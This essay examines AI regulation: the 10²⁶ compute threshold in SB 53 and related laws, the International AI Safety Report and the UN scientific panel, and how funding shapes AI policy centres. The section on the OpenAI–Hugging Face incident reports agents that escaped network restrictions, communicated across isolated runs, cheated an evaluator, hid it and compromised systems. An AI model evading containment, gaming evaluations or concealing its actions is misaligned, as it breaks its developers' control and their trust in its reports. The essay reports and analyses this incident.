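The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named three inspirations for SB 53: SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the report by Newsom's academic experts. Of these, only SB 1047 could be the source of the bill's computing threshold. The EU's figure is ten times lower, and the experts recommended no figure and advised against using computing power alone. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener credited the experts with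 the bill's new transparency provisions, which are separate from the threshold. California's threshold therefore seems to have come, through the vetoed SB 1047, from a federal order that Trump had already revoked.

New York's legislature used 10²⁶ in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. This is fair for much of New York's final wording but not for the threshold. Singer and co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar also worked on the Californian experts' report, so they are partly assessing the influence of their own work.

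### What drafters left behind

Someone drafting a law can copy a threshold in one line and defend it by citing another government's law. The reservations that came with the threshold are harder to copy because they have to be turned into procedures, which means paying staff to run them. The EU did this to some extent by letting officials consider factors other than computing power, while California's officials can only recommend changes.

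Biden's order set a threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than the general one, which suggests its drafters knew that a fairly small model could be dangerous in some fields. SB 53 repeats the general threshold but omits the biological one. A specialised model that helps design pathogens is a clear example of the danger that a size test misses, though supporters could reply that the bill is meant for general-purpose systems.

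The Assembly committee's staff also misstated the units of SB 1047's threshold, describing it as 10²⁶ floating-point operations "per second". That is a million times the speed at which Biden's order began to cover computing clusters. The bill's own text was correct, so the error had no legal effect, but it suggests that officials can pass on a technical number without being sure what it measures.

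Campaigners have also adopted the figure. A proposed Californian ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists 10²⁶ operations as one of several signs of a large AI company, along with a valuation above $10 billion and more than 500 AI staff. Unlike SB 53, the measure would let a commission adjust the compute threshold by regulation.

### Efficiency, later computation and the weak link to risk

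In 2024, Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, made one of the best-known criticisms of these thresholds. As Heim and Koessler summarise it, she questioned whether training computation indicates risk at all and warned that the thresholds could soon be obsolete. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so increasingly capable models will fall below a government's threshold unless it keeps lowering it.

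Another problem is that the training total leaves out computation done after training. A model can now work through a hard question at length before it answers, which can improve the result. Two models with the same total can therefore differ widely in what they can do.

A model's risk depends on more than its capability. Bommasani and colleagues point out that training computation does not reflect how a company distributes a model or who adopts it. It also varies greatly between models for text, images and other data. In his veto message, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than those SB 1047 covered.

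Defenders mostly accept these points. When Newsom's experts invited comments on their draft, everyone who discussed compute thresholds acknowledged significant flaws, though some still thought the thresholds necessary. Defenders usually reply that a threshold is a first filter that takes little effort to apply. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer runs some tests, publishes the results and loses little.

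This reply is convincing about false alarms but much less so about dangerous models that the filter misses. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the law may never require anyone to examine it. Efficiency gains weaken the American laws more than the European one, because the EU's threshold is lower and the Commission can still regulate models below it.

### The alternatives in the California report

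Bommasani and colleagues sort possible thresholds into four kinds. Lawmakers can base a threshold on the developer, for example its revenue or number of employees; on costs, including computation; on the model's test results; or on the model's impact, such as how many people use it.

A model's user numbers become available only after its release. A law based on them could not sensibly require safeguards during training, because the company would not yet know whether the law applied to it.

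The group thought a model's test results and impact were a promising basis for safety rules, since they are closer to what legislators worry about. But experts disagree about which tests to trust, and a company that lets anyone download its model may not know how many people use it. The group thought computation might work best as a first filter, if lawmakers used it at all.

It also warned against letting companies decide alone whether a law covers them. An earlier AI rule in New York did this, which led to widespread non-compliance. The amount of computation should be a fairly good measure in this respect, since data-centre operators could in principle check a developer's figures, but the leading developers have kept their totals secret.

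### The dispute over 10²⁵ in 2026

The legal thresholds had not changed by October 2026. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives thresholds of 10²⁵ for the EU and 10²⁶ for California and New York. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states with frontier AI laws.

By then Anthropic was campaigning for a lower American threshold. It had supported SB 53 and called 10²⁶ a starting point, but from June 2026 it recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers. A federal bill it drafted uses the same figure. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in October that the bill would eventually cover start-ups far from the frontier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the costs could give richer laboratories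 an advantage. He put the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

Four days later Sam McCandlish, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, published information about training that companies usually keep secret. Most of the Claude models Anthropic had released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. He also said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had fallen outside regulation because the rules relied on 10²⁶.

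McCandlish and Sacks may both be right about different models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that "most" could still be true if Anthropic's strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, exceed 10²⁶. But a threshold that misses most of a leading developer's models in a year is a poor definition of the frontier. The Assembly committee's 2025 analysis of SB 53 cited a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much computation as in 2023. Legislators thus had more reason to expect the frontier to move well past 10²⁶ than to expect models near the frontier to stay below that figure.

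Anthropic says a threshold of 10²⁵ would affect it more than most developers, because it believes its training is more efficient. Outsiders cannot check this while other companies keep their figures secret. Sacks's concern about start-ups is reasonable if the threshold is the only test, since computation gets cheaper and more companies will reach 10²⁵. Adding a revenue test like California's would protect most start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model from the stricter duties.

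On the same day, Jared Kaplan, McCandlish's co-author from 2020 and now Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed another measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies set themselves limits based on "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, pretraining loss reflects gains from better algorithms. But it excludes the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve scientific problems, and Kaplan acknowledged that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

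California may be the first to reconsider the threshold. SB 53 gives the state's technology department until 1 January 2027 to send the legislature its first recommendations on how to define a frontier model. The department must consult academics and consider other governments' standards, and it may recommend criteria based on what models can do. In November a state report, with advice from academics including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins and Rob Reich of Stanford, proposed baseline safety standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

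## How do international scientific assessments reach governments?

In international scientific assessments, experts summarise the evidence for many governments at once, and each government decides what to do about it. The assessments are meant to bring research to legislators, some of whom copied the figure of 10²⁶ from another government's law without needing to read any. The two main ones are the International AI Safety Report and the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Both have reached ministers and diplomats, but the best-documented case of an assessment influencing a law is in California, which as a US state has no formal part in either.

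### How the two assessments work

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 asked for the first assessment. The British government publishes it and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers. The advisers comment on drafts, but a separate team of more than 30 people writes the text. That team also takes comments from senior academics, civil society groups and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It decides which comments to accept, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text.

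The countries that nominated advisers include China but not the United States, which had nominated one for the first edition. Its absence matters because most of the leading AI developers are American. Britain has a less visible influence. It owns the report's copyright, and its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal.

The UN panel has a more formal basis. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the secretary-general recommends 40 people after holding an open call and considering government nominations, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The members chose Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa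 as co-chairs.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, except military uses |
| Who chooses the experts | Governments and international bodies nominate advisers; Bengio leads a separate writing team | The secretary-general proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them |
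| Who controls the text | The writing team | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
| Who runs the secretariat | The British institute and Mila | The UN's digital technology office, with staff from two other UN agencies |
| Policy recommendations | None | The mandate is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |

The main difference between the two AI assessments and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for such bodies, is that governments do not approve the text of the AI assessments. At the IPCC, governments help define the questions and approve the summary for policymakers. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the two arrangements in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Each IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, and political disputes have made approval harder.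 The AI assessments appear every year, which suits a field that changes within months. But ministers can more easily dismiss findings that their own country's delegation never accepted.

Governments with opposing views on regulation can more easily support the same assessment if it makes no recommendations. The UN resolution would probably not have passed without a vote if the panel's task had been to tell countries which laws to adopt. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration but UN's Vision Entrenches It* criticises the panel for identifying the concentration of computing power and talent as a problem but recommending no reform that would redistribute control. The panel can answer that its mandate forbids such recommendations, but its members went beyond describing evidence in their first report and came close to making recommendations. They wrote that AI agents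 represent a change that "demands action", that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that a UN platform is a promising place for talks with developers.

### What the UN panel found

In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts see mostly the results that the companies choose to share.

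Much of the report concerns who controls AI. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models. Most governments therefore depend on systems they can neither build nor inspect. In addition, 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI.

The panel also collected examples of harms that assessments centred on English-speaking countries can easily miss. Machine translation involving Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides". In 11 poorer countries, people have made sexualised deepfakes from images of an estimated 1.2 million children.

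The panel reached no firm conclusion on several subjects. An American study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from ethical codes to statutes, but found little evidence of how well they work. This may be the most important gap for legislators, because the report can help persuade a government that a danger is real but offers little help in choosing how to regulate it, such as whether to use audits or fines.

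### The brief on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also publish short briefs between its annual reports. Its first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, examined a security breach and came out in September 2026. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps.

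In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it noted that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

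In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel blamed a model for a company's failure. They say the agents did what their developers had built them to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces any norms. They also object to the panel's language, such as its statement that some agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward. They want governments to rely on corporate liability, which doesn't require anyone to agree on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

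The panel partly anticipates these criticisms in its brief, explaining that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour that follows from companies' choices. It also discusses liability, but notes that courts may struggle to establish what caused a harm and that some losses would be too large for one firm to cover. The two explanations are compatible, since a company can be negligent in testing a misaligned system. Still, the emphasis may affect policy. An official who accepts the panel's account has a reason to fund research on controlling agents, while one who agrees with Tucker and colleagues would start with the courts.

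The panel released the brief as an unedited advance version, and Oweke notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Early release gives governments timely advice on an incident, but critics are more likely to find weaknesses that reviewers might have caught.

### Which governments have used the findings?

The UN panel's official route to governments is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where it must present its annual report. At the first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, participants discussed the panel's findings in four thematic groups, eTrade for all reported. Panel member Sonia Livingstone told the meeting about its evidence on deepfakes of children, according to *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* (Johnson, 2026). Governments therefore heard the findings, but each dialogue's formal product is a summary by its two co-chairs, and participants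 had also sent in some 1,600 written contributions, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. A point in that summary could therefore have come from someone other than the panel.

The second dialogue should provide better evidence. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, it will take place in New York in May 2027, and the panel's next annual report will inform it. The dialogue's co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which anyone will be able to compare with the panel's findings. Governments will also have some leverage over the panel, because the General Assembly may decide on the panel's future in the session that starts in September 2027.

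The main diplomatic event for the International AI Safety Report was the New Delhi summit, where Bengio discussed it with Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the British institute's director, Adam Beaumont (Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026). The British and Indian ministers responsible for AI had each written a foreword. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his to link safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data, which were already Indian priorities. The voluntary New Delhi Declaration also focused on development and access, so it is weak evidence that negotiators had used the report.

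António Guterres's speeches in November 2026 are closer to the UN panel's work. In Barbados he said that openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, Xinhua reported. The panel had pointed out two months earlier that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. The day after the Barbados speech, Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because their makers had to answer for them, according to Xinhua. The panel had also drawn on aviation and nuclear power in its brief.

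These similarities suggest that Guterres or his staff used the brief, but comparisons between AI and aviation are common, and he put more weight on companies' accountability than the panel had. The framework he asked for could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He had already called for a common framework in September, so the panel probably gave him arguments for a proposal he would have made anyway. Governments have not adopted the proposal.

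The sequence of events in Europe is even weaker evidence of the UN panel's influence. The EU's AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about breaches of containment after the panel published its brief. But OpenAI and Hugging Face had already disclosed the incident, and the Office has its own scientific panel, which also includes Bengio, so it did not need the UN brief to know what to ask.

The link from international assessment to law is best documented in California. Bommasani and colleagues took their central dilemma from the first International AI Safety Report, and several of their own proposals then became part of SB 53. The international report therefore helped to justify a law whose main purpose is to produce evidence, but the distinctive details that Senator Scott Wiener took from the Californian group did not come from that report.

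### How much evidence should governments wait for?

Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting too early and waiting too long an "evidence dilemma". The UN panel credits the international report for the idea but gives most weight to the danger of waiting. When the panel launched its report, Guterres left out the danger of acting too early and said, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The message became easier to put in a speech each time, but a government that hears only Guterres's version won't learn about the harm a bad rule can do.

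In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that evidence is essential, but that a very high standard of proof makes governments neglect risks that are hard to study. They add that such a standard can help companies delay regulation, as it did for tobacco and oil firms. They propose that governments start with rules that help people discover and study risks. Their 15 goals for regulation include registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

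This approach works best for duties that impose little burden and reveal a lot. A government cannot use it alone to decide whether to block the release of a model that might be dangerous, because that decision also depends on how much risk the government will accept. The comparison with tobacco is also limited, because companies may not yet have any findings to hide about some AI risks. For example, the UN panel wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological weapons, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood.

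Tucker and colleagues argue that governments need not settle disputed claims about catastrophe before acting, because corporate misconduct is already a sufficient reason. This is persuasive when a company's system has damaged someone else's computers, but less helpful when a harm would be too large for a court to repair afterwards.

In 2025, Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the Californian report, proposed instead that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, work to establish what researchers agree on about AI policy. He argued that several bodies produce or summarise evidence on AI policy but none does this. He suggested starting with pilots based on lessons from the IPCC. He rejected the likely objections that AI researchers disagree too much and that policy is not the conference's business.

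If the conference worked, governments would find it harder to pick the expert who suited them, as Canadian politicians could do during the debate over AIDA. It would have authority on technical questions, such as whether a test can detect deception, but much less on liability or the powers of regulators, which few machine-learning researchers study. Many of its participants work for companies that AI regulation would bind, so the organisers would need conflict-of-interest rules before governments could rely on the result.

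### Disputes over who sits on the UN panel

The United States objected to the panel when the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026. An American representative said the country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticised "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the panel, the Inquirer reported. Two of the 40 members are nonetheless American, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

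The UN defends the selection by saying that the members came from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review by three organisations. Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, named these as the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's own digital office. All three belong to the UN system and now provide staff for the panel's secretariat, so the review was less independent than the UN suggests. The process also had to balance expertise against geography, gender and nominations from governments, and outsiders cannot tell how much each counted in a particular choice. Geographical balance also has scientific value, because a panel drawn from a few rich countries would be less likely to notice problems such as mistranslations in Tigrinya.

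Oweke is also concerned that four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, although governments broadly agreed that the panel should be free of such companies' influence. The UN requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, whereas the EU bars employees of model providers from its own panel. Four people cannot control a consensus among 40 members, and they may understand the newest models better than the other members do. But readers of the panel's reports cannot see which passages the four argued for or against.

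In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) ask how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Part of the uncertainty comes from the founding resolution. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text that did not explain how the panel would make its rules of procedure. The panel would answer more of the criticism by publishing who drafted each chapter and who stepped aside from it than by stating generally that members serve in a personal capacity.

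### How the definition of AI changed

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises a single passage of the July report. He argues that official definitions of AI have gradually obscured the role of developers. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The table compares that revision with the two later definitions.

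| Element | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | UN panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A "machine-based system" | A "machine-based system" | "Machine systems" that "perceive, learn and act" |
| Objectives | "Explicit or implicit" | "Explicit or implicit" | Not mentioned |
| Autonomy | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | A system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems have "varying degrees of autonomy" |
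| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | The same four | The same four, plus actions |
| How systems learn | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | From "experience represented by data" |

The wording changed, but not steadily in one direction, because the EU restored the idea that somebody designs the system. The OECD also had a technical reason for dropping "human-defined", because a system can acquire objectives from its training that nobody wrote down. Salvaggio's argument is stronger for the UN text, in which the panel mentions neither design nor objectives. A few lines later the panel refers to human culture, but only as a source of training data.

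The definitions don't necessarily hide who is responsible. The EU's definition determines which systems the AI Act covers, and other articles place duties on the companies that develop, sell or use them. The UN panel's passage has no legal effect, and the rest of its report discusses developers at length. The panel wrote that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. In a passage on online influence that Salvaggio himself quotes, it called design and deployment decisions the main causes of harm.

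The UN definition could do more damage if legislators copied it without the surrounding text, as they copied the American compute threshold without its reservations. A law about systems that "perceive, learn and act" would still need to specify who must comply. Legislators who want a ready-made definition have good reason to choose the OECD's or the EU's, which governments negotiated for use in rules.

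### Dialogues, research agendas and summit proposals

Some scientists address governments without waiting for a formal assessment. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers since October 2023, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed several red lines, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Two months later, ministers at the Seoul AI summit named autonomous replication without "explicit human approval or permission" as a source of severe risk.

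The match is unusually close for a diplomatic text, and the timing fits. But organisations that test AI had been studying autonomous replication since 2023, so officials could have taken the idea from them. China also did not sign the Seoul statement, although the dialogues exist mainly to bring Chinese and Western experts together. At most, the scientists influenced the wording that other governments accepted.

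Singapore's government has gathered a similar group to agree on research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Alibaba and the state AI safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. This edition adds a fourth area of research, preparing society for AI failures and misuse, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

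The consensus states that it is "not a policy document", and its most likely users are research funders and standards bodies. Agreement was easier because competitors lose little by sharing safety research. Officials from India's IT ministry and the EU AI Office contributed, as did staff of Singapore's regulator, who helped coordinate the writing. Governments can therefore shape the document as well as be influenced by it. If Singapore later adopts one of the ten principles, it will be able to cite international experts in support of an idea its own officials helped to draft.

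Researchers at Oxford have concentrated on how governments organise assessments and summits. In August 2024 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment proposed two parallel assessments, a broad one under the UN and an independent one on risks from advanced AI. Governments now have much the same arrangement. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the 2026 edition of their report, partly to complement the UN panel's work.

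The proposal deserves limited credit for this. The Bletchley governments had already started one of the two assessments, and UN negotiators had put a scientific panel into a draft agreement months before the proposal appeared. The Oxford and Carnegie researchers are more likely to have influenced the clearer division of subjects, though anyone who wanted to avoid duplication could have suggested it.

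Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) addressed the UN panel's design in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* while diplomats were still negotiating. They revised the paper to take account of the first draft of the resolution, four months before the General Assembly adopted the final version. The paper discusses how to balance scientific rigour with political legitimacy. Governments were arguing about the same question, so the overlap alone does not show that the paper influenced them.

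Oxford researchers and their co-authors also published proposals in 2025 on how future AI summits should choose hosts and participants, set the agenda and provide a secretariat. The proposals share a weakness with much academic advice to governments, because the people who would have to adopt them benefit from the existing arrangement. Each host can use a summit to promote its own priorities, as India did in 2026.

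## Who pays for the centres, and who is left out?

University centres depend on money from foundations, technology companies and governments, many of which have their own views on how to regulate AI. Critics say this lets donors buy influence over the rules. They also say that governments consult experts from a small community of people with similar opinions, mostly from a few rich countries.

### Where the money comes from

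CSET has received some of the largest grants. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, launched the centre in January 2019 with $55 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It added $8 million in January 2021 and, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, another $38.9 million that August. The three grants total almost $102 million.

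Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. By October 2023 it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023).

| Centre | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, Georgetown | Open Philanthropy | Almost $102 million in three grants, 2019 to 2021 |
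| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | $5.6 million to start the centre, 2016 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | Leverhulme Trust | £10 million to start the centre, 2016 |
| Mila, Montreal | Google | $10 million in three commitments, 2016 to 2022 |
| CAISA, Denmark | Danish government | 50 million kroner for the first three years |
| Binghamton University's centre, New York | Tom Secunda and other donors; SUNY and the state | $30 million; $25 million |

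The Leverhulme Trust, whose money came from a soap manufacturer, has little to gain from any particular AI rule. Several other donors have owned shares in AI companies. Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn (who co-founded the older Cambridge centre) and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Stanford HAI runs a research grant programme with money from Michelle Yee and Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. The African hub in Cape Town belongs to a programme funded by Canadian and British development money.

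CSET's *Funding Policy* groups all its donors by the size of their gifts. Google's charitable arm and the Musk Foundation have each given between $1 million and $10 million. Microsoft and Apple have each given less than $200,000, and the chip designer Nvidia less than $15,000. In 2023 the centre said it planned to diversify its funding. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not list Open Philanthropy among its 2025 donors. The only gifts of $1 million or more that year came from Google's charitable arm and an individual, Craig Falls.

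Replacing a dominant donor is difficult. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists a grant of $275,000 for one year from October 2024. CSET would need about 47 grants of that size to match one year of Open Philanthropy's August 2021 grant. A centre that depends this heavily on one donor has a reason to keep that donor happy, even if the donor never asks for anything.

### The fellows in Washington and the advisers in London

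In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such salaries. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was directing work on AI legislation, and his three main allies on the subject each had one of these fellows. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

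Open Philanthropy paid for the fellows, who were not university advisers, and was also CSET's main donor. A senator could therefore hear similar advice from a fellow and from an academic centre without realising that both had the same funder.

Politico also traced the network in Britain. That month The Citizens, a campaigning journalism group, examined the British government's AI taskforce in a Byline Times article, *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). It noted that Google supported Mila, the institute of Yoshua Bengio, an adviser to the taskforce. It also reported that David Krueger, one of the taskforce's researchers, had helped Mila obtain $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy and had received about $2.3 million from bodies linked to effective altruism. The article does not say how much of the $2.3 million was research funding. The ministry did not respond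 when The Citizens asked how its conflict-of-interest policy worked in practice. These findings are good reasons to demand disclosure, but The Citizens did not identify any decision that the money had changed.

Critics disagree about the effect of the donors' money. Politico's sources feared that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrict companies sooner. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made the opposite complaint. According to Fortune (2025), he claimed that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had turned Americans against AI, citing a poll in which 39% of Americans, but 83% of Chinese respondents, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show what one donor achieved. Both complaints could be partly right, since a donor might promote strict rules on catastrophes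 while drawing attention away from discrimination. But neither shows that officials would have written different rules without the money.

### What the donors and centres reply

Open Philanthropy told Fortune that it supports nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. Its explanation of its 2019 grant to CSET is more useful evidence because it predates the dispute. Open Philanthropy worried then that CSET, by drawing attention to AI, might bring about regulation that "could be premature", so at least at that point it was not paying for rapid regulation.

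The same document shows how a donor can influence advice without giving instructions, by selecting people who already agree with it. Open Philanthropy backed Jason Matheny partly because it believed he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible. Helen Toner, another member of CSET's founding team, had worked for Open Philanthropy, and she became CSET's interim executive director in September 2025.

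CSET replies that its research topics come from policymakers' questions and its own staff. Employees must disclose outside interests to their managers, who can take them off a project, but the register is internal, so outsiders cannot check how well this works. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that large grants gave the centre more freedom to find important problems. That is plausible, because the two 2021 grants were for general support rather than a particular project. Open Philanthropy had said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He joined the Biden administration in 2021, and Open Philanthropy still made the $38.9 million grant that August, which suggests the centre's funding did not depend on one like-minded director.

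### The comparison with tobacco

In 1954, in advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, American cigarette companies promised to cooperate with people who protected public health. They created a research council, which by 1986 boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the science was good, but the people who controlled the money, often lawyers, rejected proposals based on the fact that smoking was dangerous and paid for research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets.

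Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) argue in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that technology companies' support for AI research could have similar effects. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for company funding. They could determine whether 149 of the professors had received any, and found that 77 of these (52%) had taken money directly from a large technology company at some point, including 20 out of 36 at Stanford and 18 out of 45 at Berkeley. The study covered the universities' computer science departments, not their AI safety centres.

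Of the 83 professors who worked on AI, 48 (58%) had received company funding at some point in their careers. The share was also 58% among professors who had published on AI ethics (19 of 33), so companies seem to have funded AI researchers in general rather than targeting their likely critics. The figures don't show whether professors with company money reached different conclusions.

Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that companies intended to influence academics. The tobacco companies' motives became clear only when litigation exposed their internal documents. Abdalla and Abdalla also accept that technology companies, unlike tobacco companies, are widely thought to have benefited society, and that researchers often need access to company systems. They are concerned that repeated contact with a funder can affect researchers who act in good faith. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published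 NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) found conflicts of interest in about a third of peer-reviewed papers on language technology, but took no position on whether these were harmful.

Some writing about AI policy has also left out its authors' company ties. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell examined a 2024 article that called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching rules. Five of its 17 authors had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. They included Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang of Stanford, who co-founded World Labs and Together.ai respectively. A note was later added that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the companies. Readers should know about such ties, though they do not reliably predict support for light regulation. The Californian report that Li co-led recommended new duties for developers.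 Funding on the other side of the argument should be disclosed too, since Krueger is the researcher whose funding The Citizens had questioned.

### How to tell whether money changed advice

Research on social media offers a partial comparison. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals. About half had authors with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only a fifth of all the papers disclosed any tie. Papers with ties were especially common in research on how users share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work. Papers with ties also received about twice as much attention on average, including more references in policy documents.

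That pattern would suit companies that prefer to blame users. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether company money had changed researchers' interests or whether companies had picked researchers who already had those interests. For advice on AI regulation, four kinds of evidence would help to separate the two:

- a centre's recommendations on the same subject before and after a donor arrived;
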